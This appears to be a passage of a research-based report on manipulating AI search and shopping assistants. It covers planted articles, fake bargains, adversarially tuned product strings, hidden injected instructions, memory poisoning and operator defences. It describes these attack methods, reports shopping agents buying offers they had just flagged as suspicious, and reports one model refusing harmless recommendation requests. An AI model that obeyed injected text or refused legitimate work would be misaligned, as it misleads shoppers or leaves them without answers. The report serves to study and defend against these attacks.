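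The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. The researchers wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations, putting one on a site the tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The tools picked up the article on the often-cited site first every time. The other sites needed at least 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got none within a week. Germain's personal website did much better than that blog, perhaps because it already had some standing with search engines.

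AI search tools can keep citing a false page after it is deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles on the eleventh day of one experiment, and some tools were still citing them when it ended four days later.

The researchers paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented medical imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had placed 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, Doubao, a Chinese assistant, cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up details. The test shows that a seller needs almost no money or skill to try this, but it was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, so it doesn't establish what the vendor could do for a camera brand.

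### Invented companies and fake bargains

The marketing agency Fractl tested whether AI models would recommend a company that doesn't exist. As ConsumerAffairs reports, Fractl put the invented company beside five real competitors in simulated search results and gave them to nine models. Six models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Two recommended it less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently left it out and explained that it could not verify the company.

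Fractl's Nicole Franco said that getting the recommendation took surprisingly little effort. But the simulation skipped retrieval, and Liu and colleagues' keyboard example shows how much that step can matter. Fractl also sells content marketing, so it benefits when companies believe that published content decides what AI recommends. Self-interest is a harder explanation for the gap between Claude Fable 5 and the other models, because that gap suggests the weakness may shrink.

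In a second study, Fractl asked several major AI platforms the same buying question twice, and about half of the recommended brands changed. Experiments on planted content therefore need many repeated runs. Without them, a story like Marketplace's, in which ChatGPT recommended an invented deodorant over real ones, shows that AI search can recommend a fake brand but not how often it does.

Planted claims could cost shoppers money more directly when an AI agent makes the purchase. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on choosing Christmas presents from the catalogues of invented shops. Some catalogues included an offer that was too good to be true, such as a $6 candle with a perfect rating and 39,000 reviews among similar candles costing $24 to $40. The models picked the fake offer in 1,202 of the 3,240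 runs that contained one.

According to *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), a Russian news report on the test, Claude Opus 5.5 never chose the fake in 360 runs, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, chose it in 60% of runs and Gemini 4 Argon in 16%. Models chose the fake 65% of the time when it came first in the list and 34% of the time in other positions. Manic ran the models directly rather than through the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps, which may have extra checks, so the rates may not apply to real purchases.

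The models bought the fake 19% of the time when the shopper stated no preference, 40% when the shopper asked for the best product, and 53% when the shopper asked for the best value. Training a model to follow only its user would not help here, because the models were following their user. They needed to doubt the catalogue and act on that doubt. In 315 runs the model remarked that the offer looked suspicious, but in 137 of those it bought the product anyway. No model asked the shopper to check the price.

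## How much edited product text gains, and whether it can be detected

An online shop's assistant chooses among descriptions that sellers wrote. A seller who wants to rank higher can add an instruction to the description, add text that software has tuned against a model, or rewrite the description well. Nestaas and colleagues measured such edits by recommendation rate, Pfrommer and colleagues by gain in rank, and Aggarwal and colleagues by share of the answer, so their results don't show which kind of edit works best. Later benchmarks tested many kinds of edit under the same conditions, and some also tested whether a shop could detect them.

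### A common scale

In these benchmarks, a language model, called the ranker, ranks a list of products for a shopper's request using the products' descriptions. One seller then edits its own description, and the ranker ranks the same products again. The benchmarks don't test retrieval, because every product is already on the list.

Normalised rank gain is the number of places the edited product rose, divided by the distance from last place to first:

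(rank before − rank after) / (list length − 1)

A product that rises from 7th to 4th in a list of ten scores (7 − 4) / (10 − 1) = 0.33. A jump from last to first scores 1, and a fall gives a negative score. An average gain of 0.125 on a list of ten is 0.125 × 9, or about one place. Averages can mislead, because the figure would be almost the same if one product in nine jumped from last to first and the other eight did not move.

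Caville and colleagues used this formula for the restaurants and hotels they tested, but counted the best rank reached in up to 20 attempts. Their result of 0.96 for planted claims therefore overstates what a seller would gain from a single edit.

### Tuned strings, repeated trials and plain rewriting

The idea of tuning product text by computer comes from Kumar and Lakkaraju's *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024). They gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, details of ten invented coffee machines and asked it for an affordable one. Software added a string of tokens to one machine's listing and repeatedly swapped tokens to make the reply more likely to begin with that machine. A $199 machine that the model had almost never recommended came first after 100 rounds of swapping, and the finished string looked like gibberish.

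The string's effect also depended on the order of the products. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled them, the string improved the $199 machine's ranking in only about 40% of runs. For an $89 machine that usually came second, the string lowered the ranking about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the products during tuning as well made the strings much more reliable. The method needs access to the model's internal weights, which anyone can download for Llama but not for ChatGPT or Gemini.

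Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared this method and two of its descendants with 12 others. They took 729 products in 83 lists, made each product the target in turn, and gave the ranker every list in ten shuffled orders, counting the product's median place. Their main ranker was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its results were these:

| Edit | What the seller needs | Average normalised rank gain | Products moved up to first place |
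|---|---|---|---|
| String tuned on the ranker's weights (three methods) | The weights | 0.013 to 0.031 | 0% to 10% |
| Persuasive text that a model wrote in one go | Nothing | 0.053 | 7% |
| Description rewritten in a fixed style (six strongest of ten) | Nothing | 0.079 to 0.125 | 9% to 22% |
| Text improved by repeated trials against the ranker | Many queries to the ranker | 0.179 | 24% |

The last row is the method that Pfrommer and colleagues used. It took an average of 37 candidate texts per product and raised products by about one and a half places on a list of ten. The same writing model without feedback gained 0.053, so feedback more than tripled the gain. The method's lead over the best rewriting style is less certain, because it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons and nearly vanished when GPT-4o-mini did the ranking.

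Surprisingly, the attackers with the most access did worst. Their tuning software used its own prompt, while the benchmark ranked products under a different one. A seller who had downloaded a shop's model would face the same problem, because they still wouldn't know the shop's prompt. Repeated trials avoid it because each one runs under the ranker's real prompt. Nimase and colleagues did not tune strings on the real prompt, so they measured how much of their effect tuned strings lose under a different prompt, not how strong they could be.

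### Why the test script changed the result five-fold

StealthRank is one of the three string-tuning methods. Nimase and colleagues tested the strings that its published software had produced. The average gain was 0.25, or more than two places in a list of ten, under StealthRank's own test script, but only 0.05 under the shared test. On one set of product lists, the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03.

The scripts differed in several ways. StealthRank's software wrapped the input in Llama 2's formatting for speakers' turns, although the ranker was Llama 3.1. It also used a different product list layout and different wording for the shopper's request, and the shared test took the median over ten product orders. Nimase and colleagues changed all of these together, so they can't say which mattered most. The most likely explanation is that the software had fitted the strings to the exact text around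 them. Kumar and Lakkaraju's string lost much of its effect after a change in product order alone.

A large gain in a paper on tuned strings may therefore be weak evidence of what a real shop would gain. The size of the gain also depends on the ranker, even for ordinary rewriting. One rewriting style that combined all the others gained 0.279 on Mistral 7B but 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini, where no method gained more than 0.099. The order of the methods was more stable, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between rankers. All four language-model rankers were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the order of the methods is a better guide to current products than the size of the gains.

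### What rewriting gains in other tests

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found much less benefit from rewriting. The study used about 1,900 queries in six domains, three about products (shop goods, video games and books) and three about answering questions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the documents and then answered from them, and the researchers measured how much earlier the answer cited a document after it was edited.

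Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain gave a statistically significant gain, all of them for products. The largest came from putting a summary for AI readers at the top of a shop listing, which moved it up 0.36 places on average. With this method, 61% of listings did not move, 26% rose and 13% fell. When Claude 3.5 Haiku did the ranking, no method gave a significant gain, and every rewriting method moved shop listings down on average.

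Moving an unedited document to the top of the model's input helped far more than rewriting it. For shop goods, the move gained 2.77 places with GPT-4o-mini, nearly eight times as much as the best rewrite. Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary SEO, which can improve a document's position in the input, still matters more than polishing text for a model.

They also tested what happens as more sellers rewrite their product text. In lists of ten, they let one seller use a method, then two, and so on up to all ten. The average gain per seller shrank steadily and approached zero when all ten used it, partly because a product can move up only if another moves down. Early adopters gain by pushing other sellers down, which gives those sellers a reason to rewrite too.

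*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) used longer and more realistic requests, adapting 13,746 queries from a Reddit forum about durable goods and pairing each with ten Amazon listings. The revised paper uses newer rankers: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The rewriting model never saw the shopper's request, since a seller can't know it in advance.

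GPT-4.1 first rewrote listings in fifteen styles that marketers might try. Only four styles raised the product's average place across the five rankers, and the best raised it by 0.14. An advertising style lowered the product by one to two places, depending on the ranker. Switching to a better writing model helped more than any of the styles. When asked in one sentence to make the description rank higher, GPT-5 and Claude raised the product by almost 0.6 places on average, while GPT-4o-mini lowered it by about 0.4.

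Bagga and colleagues then had a model revise the fifteen sets of instructions over many rounds, using the rankers' results as feedback. This improved results for 63 of 75 combinations of style and ranker. The revised instructions became very similar, asking for a clear summary, headings and bullet points, the words buyers use, typical uses of the product, and no invented facts. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, the best of them still gained only about 0.3 places on average, half of what GPT-5 and Claude achieved from one sentence. Longer descriptions did no better than shorter ones.

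### Why the studies seem to disagree

The three benchmarks' results are closer than their headline findings suggest. The headline finding of GEO-BENCH is that rewriting works, that of C-SEO Bench is that it mostly doesn't, and that of E-GEO is that it works if done methodically. On a common scale, the best rewriting style in GEO-BENCH gained about one place out of ten on Llama and three-quarters of a place on GPT-4o-mini, compared with about a third of a place in C-SEO Bench and just over half a place in E-GEO. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* also treats the results of C-SEO Bench and E-GEO as compatible.

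The remaining difference probably comes from how the tests were set up. Puerto and colleagues asked for five recommendations out of ten products and measured the order of citations, whereas the other two studies had the model rank the whole list. Nimase and colleagues also used shortened product descriptions for most of their targets. A short text benefits more from added detail than a full Amazon listing does, though they did not test whether this explains the difference.

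Edits with the same name can also be quite different. "Authoritative" rewriting gained 0.083 in GEO-BENCH, but in E-GEO it lowered products by 1.4 places on GPT-5, a score of about −0.16. Nimase and colleagues had dropped the request for guarantees from the instructions, while Bagga and colleagues kept it and told their rankers to mark down exaggerated guarantees. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, object to such comparisons because if one method may rewrite a whole page and another may only add a sentence, a higher score can reflect greater freedom rather than a better method. They propose that benchmarks record which part of a text each method changes, how, and what the change is meant to affect.

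Aggarwal and colleagues found gains of up to 40% in share of the answer, but Puerto and colleagues point out that a longer mention does not necessarily appear earlier.

### Whether filters can spot the edits

Nimase and colleagues tried three kinds of filter on the edited descriptions.

A keyword filter that looks for 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "best" or "top choice", flagged 6% of the unedited descriptions. A perplexity filter, which measures how unpredictable the wording is, catches tuned strings because they made descriptions 1.6 to 9 times as unpredictable. The strong rewrites and the texts from repeated trials were more predictable than the originals and would pass, much like the planted forum comments that Zhang and colleagues tested.

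The third filter was another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, which judged whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system and not inform a buyer. Given one text from the repeated trials and one original, it gave the edited text the higher suspicion score 95% of the time. That sounds decisive, but a shop has to choose a cut-off. Nimase and colleagues set the cut-off so that the judge, like the keyword filter, flagged 6% of originals. They then replaced every flagged edit with the original text and measured how much of the average gain was left:

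| Edit | Gain before filtering | Left after the model judge | Left after the keyword filter | Left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned string (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| Repeated trials, Llama writing | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Repeated trials, Qwen writing | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| All rewriting styles combined | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
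| Added statistics | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Summary for AI readers | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.046 |

The two filters miss different kinds of edits. The judge caught three-quarters of the descriptions with added quotations or statistics but only a tenth of those rewritten in an authoritative tone. The keyword filter caught most of the combined rewrites, which are full of superlatives, but few of the descriptions with added statistics. Using both filters raised the share of original descriptions flagged to about 10%. Even with both, the texts Qwen wrote through repeated trials kept nearly half their gain.

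A badly set filter would harm honest sellers. When a cut-off was chosen on four of the benchmark's five collections to flag 5% of originals, it flagged 43% of the originals in the fifth. The attackers in these tests also never tried to get past the judge, and a seller who could test texts against it would probably avoid detection more often.

Detection seems to improve when the model is asked a more specific question. In *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a model scored each listing for five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, popularity and urgency, attacks on rivals, and a story that leads to a verdict. In one of the paper's examples, an added review of a car hose described testing several brands, criticised named competitors and declared this hose the winner. The hose went from tenth place to first.

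Combined with two simpler filters, the method caught 90% of texts that imitated step-by-step reasoning and 96% of fake reviews, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. Of 467 attacks that had pushed a product or page into the top three, it flagged 449. It did much worse on ordinary web passages than on Amazon listings, catching half of the reasoning texts and 77% of the reviews on the web passages. It also misses rewrites that only sound assertive, which the judge in GEO-BENCH mostly missed too. These rewrites contain no specific trick for the judge to find, and many honest sellers write the same way.

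*GEO-Flag* (2026) describes a detector for whole web pages. When it classes a page as optimised for AI search, a second system extracts the links the page cites and assesses whether they can be verified. The link check is closer to what a shopper needs to know, because whether a page is optimised doesn't determine whether it is accurate.

### Telling the ranker to penalise manipulation

The rankers in E-GEO had a simpler defence. Their prompt told them to put products with misleading, manipulative or unrealistic descriptions towards the bottom, including any that asked to be ranked first, and to list those products separately as questionable. Bagga and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rewrite 200 listings in each of fourteen manipulative ways. Dividing their results by nine puts them on the scale of normalised rank gain:

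| Edit | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open instruction to rank the product first | −0.43 | −0.44 | −0.36 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Hidden instruction posing as a system message | −0.42 | −0.44 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.38 |
| Invented precise statistics | −0.36 | −0.18 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Imitating the style models prefer | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
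| Plain rewrite by GPT-5 (2,000 listings) | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.08 |

A hidden instruction injected into the product text lowered the product by three to four places out of ten on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, but was the most effective edit in the table on DeepSeek and Llama. DeepSeek listed the product as questionable in 77% of those cases and still moved it up by an average of two and a half places. The shopping agents in Manic's test made a similar mistake when they flagged an offer as suspicious and then bought it.

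Every run included the clause, so the experiment can't show how much the clause and the models' training each contributed to the resistance. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that larger and more capable models were generally easier to manipulate in this way.

Bagga and colleagues also had a model improve four sets of rewriting instructions over six rounds so that listings would rank high without being flagged. Instructions that began by demanding extreme superlatives initially got every listing flagged and lowered the product four places on GPT-5. After six rounds, the instructions asked for neutral, factual prose, rankers flagged fewer than 8% of the listings, and the product rose half a place on GPT-5. Bagga and colleagues conclude that with such a clause in place, sellers gain by improving their content rather than by manipulation.

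That holds for the cruder attacks on the three stronger rankers, but imitating the style that models prefer fits less well. The rankers flagged it in only 3% to 18% of cases, and it gained an average of 0.7 places, more than twice as much as the best honest instructions given to the same writing model.

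## What search operators can do to stop it

A seller's text passes through several pieces of software before it affects a shopper's answer, and an operator can intervene at each one.

### Reading the page as a visitor sees it

Operators can load each page as a browser would and give the model only the text a visitor could read. This removes white text on a white background, one-pixel text and comments in the code, whether they contain instructions or claims. Training a model to ignore instructions doesn't stop hidden claims, which still sometimes worked on Gemini-3-Flash in the test by Chen and colleagues.

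The method does nothing about visible text, which was the most common form of injection in Unit 42's cases. Nestaas and colleagues note that their attacks did not need hidden text, and that hiding the text only made the attacks harder for people to notice. Search snippets are another gap, because a search engine can take them from the description in a page's metadata, which visitors don't see. Chen and colleagues put a promotion in the snippet and left the page neutral. This attack succeeded in only 1.2% of attempts, so the gap looks small.

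Loading pages in full takes more computing than extracting the text from their code. A strict rule against hidden text would also discard legitimate text, such as image descriptions and answers that appear only when a visitor clicks a question.

### Keeping suspect pages out of the results

Search engines already demote or exclude spam, and Google's spam policy covers attempts to manipulate its AI answers. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that the search stage of AI search removes old black-hat SEO, but text aimed at the answering model still gets through.

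In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a screen that checks search results before the model receives them. It scores each page on how well it matches the question, whether it shows signs of search spam (such as repeated key terms or copied passages), and how much its wording resembles an instruction. The screen removes pages that score above a cut-off and replaces them with the next results on the list.

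A screen that looks for both instructions and spam was tested by planting four kinds of page containing instructions among 5,183 scientific abstracts and running 300 questions. With an ordinary keyword search, the screen reduced how often the planted page reached the top ten from 94% to 16%. Averaged over three search methods, it left 15% of planted pages in the top ten and hardly changed the ranking of honest pages. Screening only for instructions left 42%, and screening only for spam left 14% but badly damaged the ranking of honest pages.

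The screen wrongly removed about 0.6% of honest results, slightly more than the 0.5% Zhou and colleagues aimed for. Instructions phrased as questions or casual conversation got through about half the time, and a seller could easily phrase a request for a recommendation that way. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test the screen against an attacker who rewrites pages to beat it. They couldn't measure how many answers it would protect, because the two small models they tried never clearly obeyed a planted instruction, even without the screen.

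Some pages contain neither spam nor instructions, only true text that a seller has rewritten in the style models prefer. Fact-checkers and instruction detectors have nothing to find in these pages, so they need a different approach. Li and colleagues trained a small ranking model on sets of three pages: an original page, a version rewritten by a GEO method, and another unmodified page relevant to the same question. The ranking model learned to place both unmodified pages above the rewritten one. The answering model also received written guidance, drawn from earlier successes and failures, on which sources to treat warily. Across seven rewriting methods and five answering models, attack success fell from 50% to 6% on average, and the models kept 94% of their use of honest evidence.

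Nobody had rewritten those honest pages for the test. Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not method. A ranking model can detect only the method, so it would probably also demote a careful seller who had added true statistics to a product page.

### Telling the model which text to trust

Once a page is in the model's input, the operator can mark it as data, for example by wrapping it in special markers and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. This is easy to do but doesn't help much. In tests reported in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), marking the outside text lowered the success rate of attacks that tamper with the user's task from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made no difference on Kimi K2.5. Models also completed slightly more of their ordinary tasks with the marking, so operators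 have little reason to leave it out.

Marking works only if the model acts on the marks, so developers also train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI researchers proposed this approach in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy". Later methods apply the same idea with different training. SecAlign, for example, trains a model to prefer replies that ignore an injected instruction over replies that follow it. OpenAI now uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate injections for training its models.

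This training works much better against some instructions than others. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, gave seven models about 1,400 tasks, such as answering a question or summarising text, each with an instruction planted in the source document. One question asked what the adrenal gland produces for the sympathetic nervous system, which is adrenaline and noradrenaline. An off-topic instruction told the model to send the user to a login page. A subtler one told it to answer that the gland produces only adrenaline. Other subtle instructions made the answer harmful, for example by naming the wrong hormone to a paramedic. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts worked:

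| Model | Off-topic instruction | Instruction to make the answer wrong | Instruction to make the answer harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

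Gong and colleagues had already told the models that the documents were untrusted, and Meta had trained Meta-SecAlign specifically to resist injection. Most of the models now reject off-topic instructions almost every time, including advertisements such as one for computer hardware in a summary of COVID-19 symptoms. An instruction to put one camera first in a comparison of cameras is more like the subtle instructions, because the result still looks like a normal comparison.

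Such an order might not work a third of the time for a seller, who has to guess what shoppers will ask. The model that wrote the subtle instructions had the user's question, the document and a correct answer. Gong and colleagues also ran the commercial models with their reasoning switched off or set low. The hidden orders in Chen and colleagues' test also asked for on-topic recommendations, but they almost never worked when the page was one of about ten search results. Staying on topic probably helps an injection, but it isn't enough by itself.

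### What the vendors' figures measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about one attack in 27 to one in 480. If that rate applied to recommendations, a page that reached the model in 10,000 answers would still bias about 21 of them. OpenAI used GPT-Red for both the training and the test, so the figure mainly measures resistance to attacks like those used in training. The company has retired an older injection test that covered search because recent models nearly always pass it.

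In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, the success of prompt injection depended heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic has since released several newer models, so these results are better evidence of how the setting and repeated attempts affect success than of how well Claude resists prompt injection today.

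Google and Microsoft describe their defences but don't report how often they stop attacks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each defence. Gavish says training has made Gemini better at ignoring injected commands, but doesn't say by how much. Microsoft says it filters for known injection patterns, separates outside content from the user's instructions, and continuously monitors Copilot.

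Most published prompt injection tests, including those by outside researchers, concern agents that take harmful actions. Anthropic puts its injection tests for Claude Opus 5 under "agentic safety", alongside tests of malicious coding and influence campaigns. *INFUSE* (2026), an independent benchmark for agents, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across 19 models. Only 8.4% succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. A shopping assistant with the same weakness might refuse to favour the cheating seller and still give the shopper a poor answer.

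The direct tests of recommendations by Chen and colleagues and by Caville and colleagues remain the best evidence for AI search, because a model that never leaks a password could still recommend the wrong camera. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 12 published defences that had looked strong against fixed sets of attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them.

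### Filtering out injected text

Operators can also run a separate classifier that checks each passage and blocks those that look like injections. It doesn't depend on the answering model's training, and operators can update it without retraining that model. According to Gavish, Google generates many variants of each newly discovered attack and retrains its classifiers on them. In urgent cases, Google can block a specific text pattern by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining.

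The main difficulty in detecting injections is that they are very rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages per million. Zhou and colleagues' instruction detector recognised 75% of injections of kinds that were not in its training data, and wrongly flagged 0.076% of injection-free search results. On a million ordinary web pages, a detector with those rates would catch six pages with injections and wrongly flag about 760 without them. Pages that sellers have pushed up the rankings may contain injections more often than the web as a whole, in which case a larger share of the flagged pages would contain injections.

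Detectors would most often wrongly flag honest pages about prompt injection, because those pages quote the phrases a detector looks for. Google could use human reviewers to sort these out in its web scan, but nobody can review pages by hand while a shopper waits for an answer. Blocking only the suspicious sentence would harm an honest site less than dropping the whole page.

A classifier can also miss injections that read like ordinary prose. In GEO-Bench, two filters together still left nearly half the gain from some machine-written product texts in place.

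### Asking before saving to memory

An assistant with memory could show the user the exact note it is about to save, identify the page or link the request came from, and wait for approval. The user could then reject a note from a "Summarize with AI" link that also contains an instruction to remember the company. Training the model to distrust web pages doesn't stop such links.

Approval matters because a saved note can influence the assistant long afterwards. Gadgil and colleagues studied Claude Code and Codex, two agents that keep their memory in text files. They could not easily use outside text to make either agent overwrite those files, but a malicious rule they added directly could influence both the current session and later ones. One goal they tested was steering the user towards a brand. Outside text can sometimes get past an assistant's own judgement, though, as it did when Pulipaka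 and colleagues planted false memories in ChatGPT and Claude.

Approval requests interrupt users, and people who have to approve every harmless preference will soon approve notes without reading them. An operator could ask for approval only when a note names a company or tells the assistant to trust a source, or when the request to save it came from a link or a document. Copilot's memory settings let users view and delete notes, but that helps only users who think to look.

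### Tracing a recommendation to its source

The links in an AI answer don't reliably show what caused a recommendation. When Nestaas and colleagues used an injection on one page to promote another, Copilot usually didn't mention the first page. To trace a recommendation to its cause, search operators would have to show the shopper which passage changed the ranking.

An operator could remove one page from the model's input, generate the answer again, and check whether the recommendation is still there. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question in Chen and Koudas's runs, so testing every page would take 26 extra answers per question. The test would also fail when two pages make the same claim, because removing either one would not change the recommendation.

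*PI-Hunter* (2026) describes a better tool for finding injected instructions, which looks for the source of an injection in an agent's work. In tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it raised the share of injected sources found from 22–27% to 83–92%, depending on the attack. Between 80% and 92% of the sources it named were correct, up from 36–58%. The injections were explicit instructions, which stand out more than a flattering review would.

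Nestaas and colleagues list three problems with tracing. Reliable tracing was unsolved when they wrote in 2024, users may not want to check the reasons for every answer, and sellers could use the traces to learn which text persuades models. An operator could avoid the third problem by keeping the traces private, and could still use them to find pages that influence answers suspiciously often.

### Planted content and source checking

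Separating instructions from data cannot catch planted content, because planted content is data. If anything gives it away, it is the source. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash search results in which one, two or three different-looking websites praised the same product, and it recommended the product 39%, 55% and 77% of the time, respectively. Repeating a single source up to three times or moving the planted pages up or down the results made little difference. The model was apparently counting sites that agreed without checking whether they were independent.

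An operator could address this directly by checking who publishes each site, whether the pages copy one another, and whether their citations lead to an outside source. Chen and colleagues argue that defences need such checks. If an operator recognised the three websites as one seller's work, the attack's success rate might fall from 77% to about 39%. That is still high, so the operator would also need to require some independent support before recommending an unfamiliar product.

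Prompting a model to check its sources helps somewhat. When Chen and colleagues told three models to scrutinise sources, cross-check claims and watch for injections, the success rate across all types of attack fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini-3-Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. The software around the model also matters. When they ran the same models inside OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, a single forged institutional page became less effective on DeepSeek and MiniMax but 31.8 percentage points more effective on Gemini-3-Flash. Operators therefore need to test the finished product as well as the model.

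Operators could also limit how much any one page can influence an answer. Nestaas and colleagues mention a method that has a model answer separately from each part of the retrieved text and then combines the answers. It suits questions on which honest sources agree, such as who the president is. They doubt it would work for recommendations, such as which camera to buy, because honest reviewers choose different ones.

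Blocking forums and other user-written sites, as Zhang and colleagues tried, is simpler but loses first-hand experience.

All of these checks can make a system too suspicious. Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw in ten situations, using real search results with nothing planted. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model in their main test, gave no useful answer in any of the ten, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons outright. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When three planted sources praised an invented add-on, Claude refused every time and GPT-5.4-mini told the user how to install it every time. Strictly requiring independent sources would also hurt an honest new camera maker with few reviews so far.

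### What users and companies can check

Microsoft advises people to hover over an AI link before clicking it and to read any pre-filled prompt. Words such as "remember", "always" and "from now on" suggest that the prompt is meant to do more than summarise a page. Most assistants let users view and delete their saved memories, which Microsoft 365 Copilot lists under its personalisation settings. Anyone who has clicked an AI link can check their saved memories for companies they never asked the assistant to trust.

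Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The references are more useful than the explanation, since the models in Chen and colleagues' test rated their own manipulated answers far too generously. For an expensive purchase, a shopper can open the cited pages and check whether any praise comes from someone independent of the seller. Asking again with memory switched off can reveal the effect of a saved note, but it takes several tries because the recommended brands often change even when the question stays the same.

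A company that suspects someone is misusing its name, or that its staff's assistants have been manipulated, can check several places:

- It can ask the main assistants its customers' usual questions, repeat each one several times, and save the cited pages. Those pages may contain invented complaints or false comparisons.
- Searching a suspicious page's source code for the company's name can reveal text that visitors don't see.
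- It can look for websites that claim to be its official site, like the fake betting site that Unit 42 found.
- Its own website needs checking too. SEO software, sharing plugins and visitors' comments can all add instructions that the company never wrote.
- Its security team can search emails, chat messages and browsing records for links to AI assistants with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" in the prompt. Microsoft has published ready-made searches for its own security products.

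If the company finds a false page, it can report the page to the search operator and ask the website's owner or host to remove it. Liu and colleagues found that some tools keep citing deleted pages for days, so the company should repeat its questions after the page has gone.

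## Who is harmed and whether it is wrong

A shopper who buys a worse camera because of an injected instruction will probably never find out. No published case seems to trace a buyer's loss to an injection, so the evidence of harm is indirect. Much of it concerns how people treat AI answers in general.

### How often people check an AI answer

Many people now get their information this way. Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025, and more than half said they used AI to search the web, according to Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*

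In March 2025, 900 US adults let the Pew Research Center record the web pages they visited (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). When a Google search produced an AI Overview, people clicked one of its cited sources in only 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI Overview and 15% of visits without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether when an AI Overview appeared (26% against 16%). The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the length and wording of the search. People who didn't click may still have checked the answer another way, and many of the searches can't have been about anything worth checking.

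Usability tests find more clicking than Pew did. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* reports a study in which 19% of phone users and 7.4% of desktop users clicked a citation. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior*, in 38% of sessions users also opened a second source to verify what they had read, and they were more careful about health and money than about coupons. Participants in usability tests usually work through set tasks, which may make them more careful than Pew's panel, who were doing their own searches.

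Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even so, the students rarely opened the references, and the highest click rate, for ChatGPT, was about 12%. They rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5, including some with poor references.

In three surveys, well under half of people said they check AI answers, though the share varied with the question. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey in which fewer than one in three users verify AI content, and Digiday cites another that puts the figure at 8%. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK study by Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

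Comparing answers from several chatbots may be the most helpful way to check for prompt injection, but the survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that it was among the least common ways people check answers. An injection often works on one model and fails on another, so a second chatbot might expose a biased answer even when its cited sources look fine.

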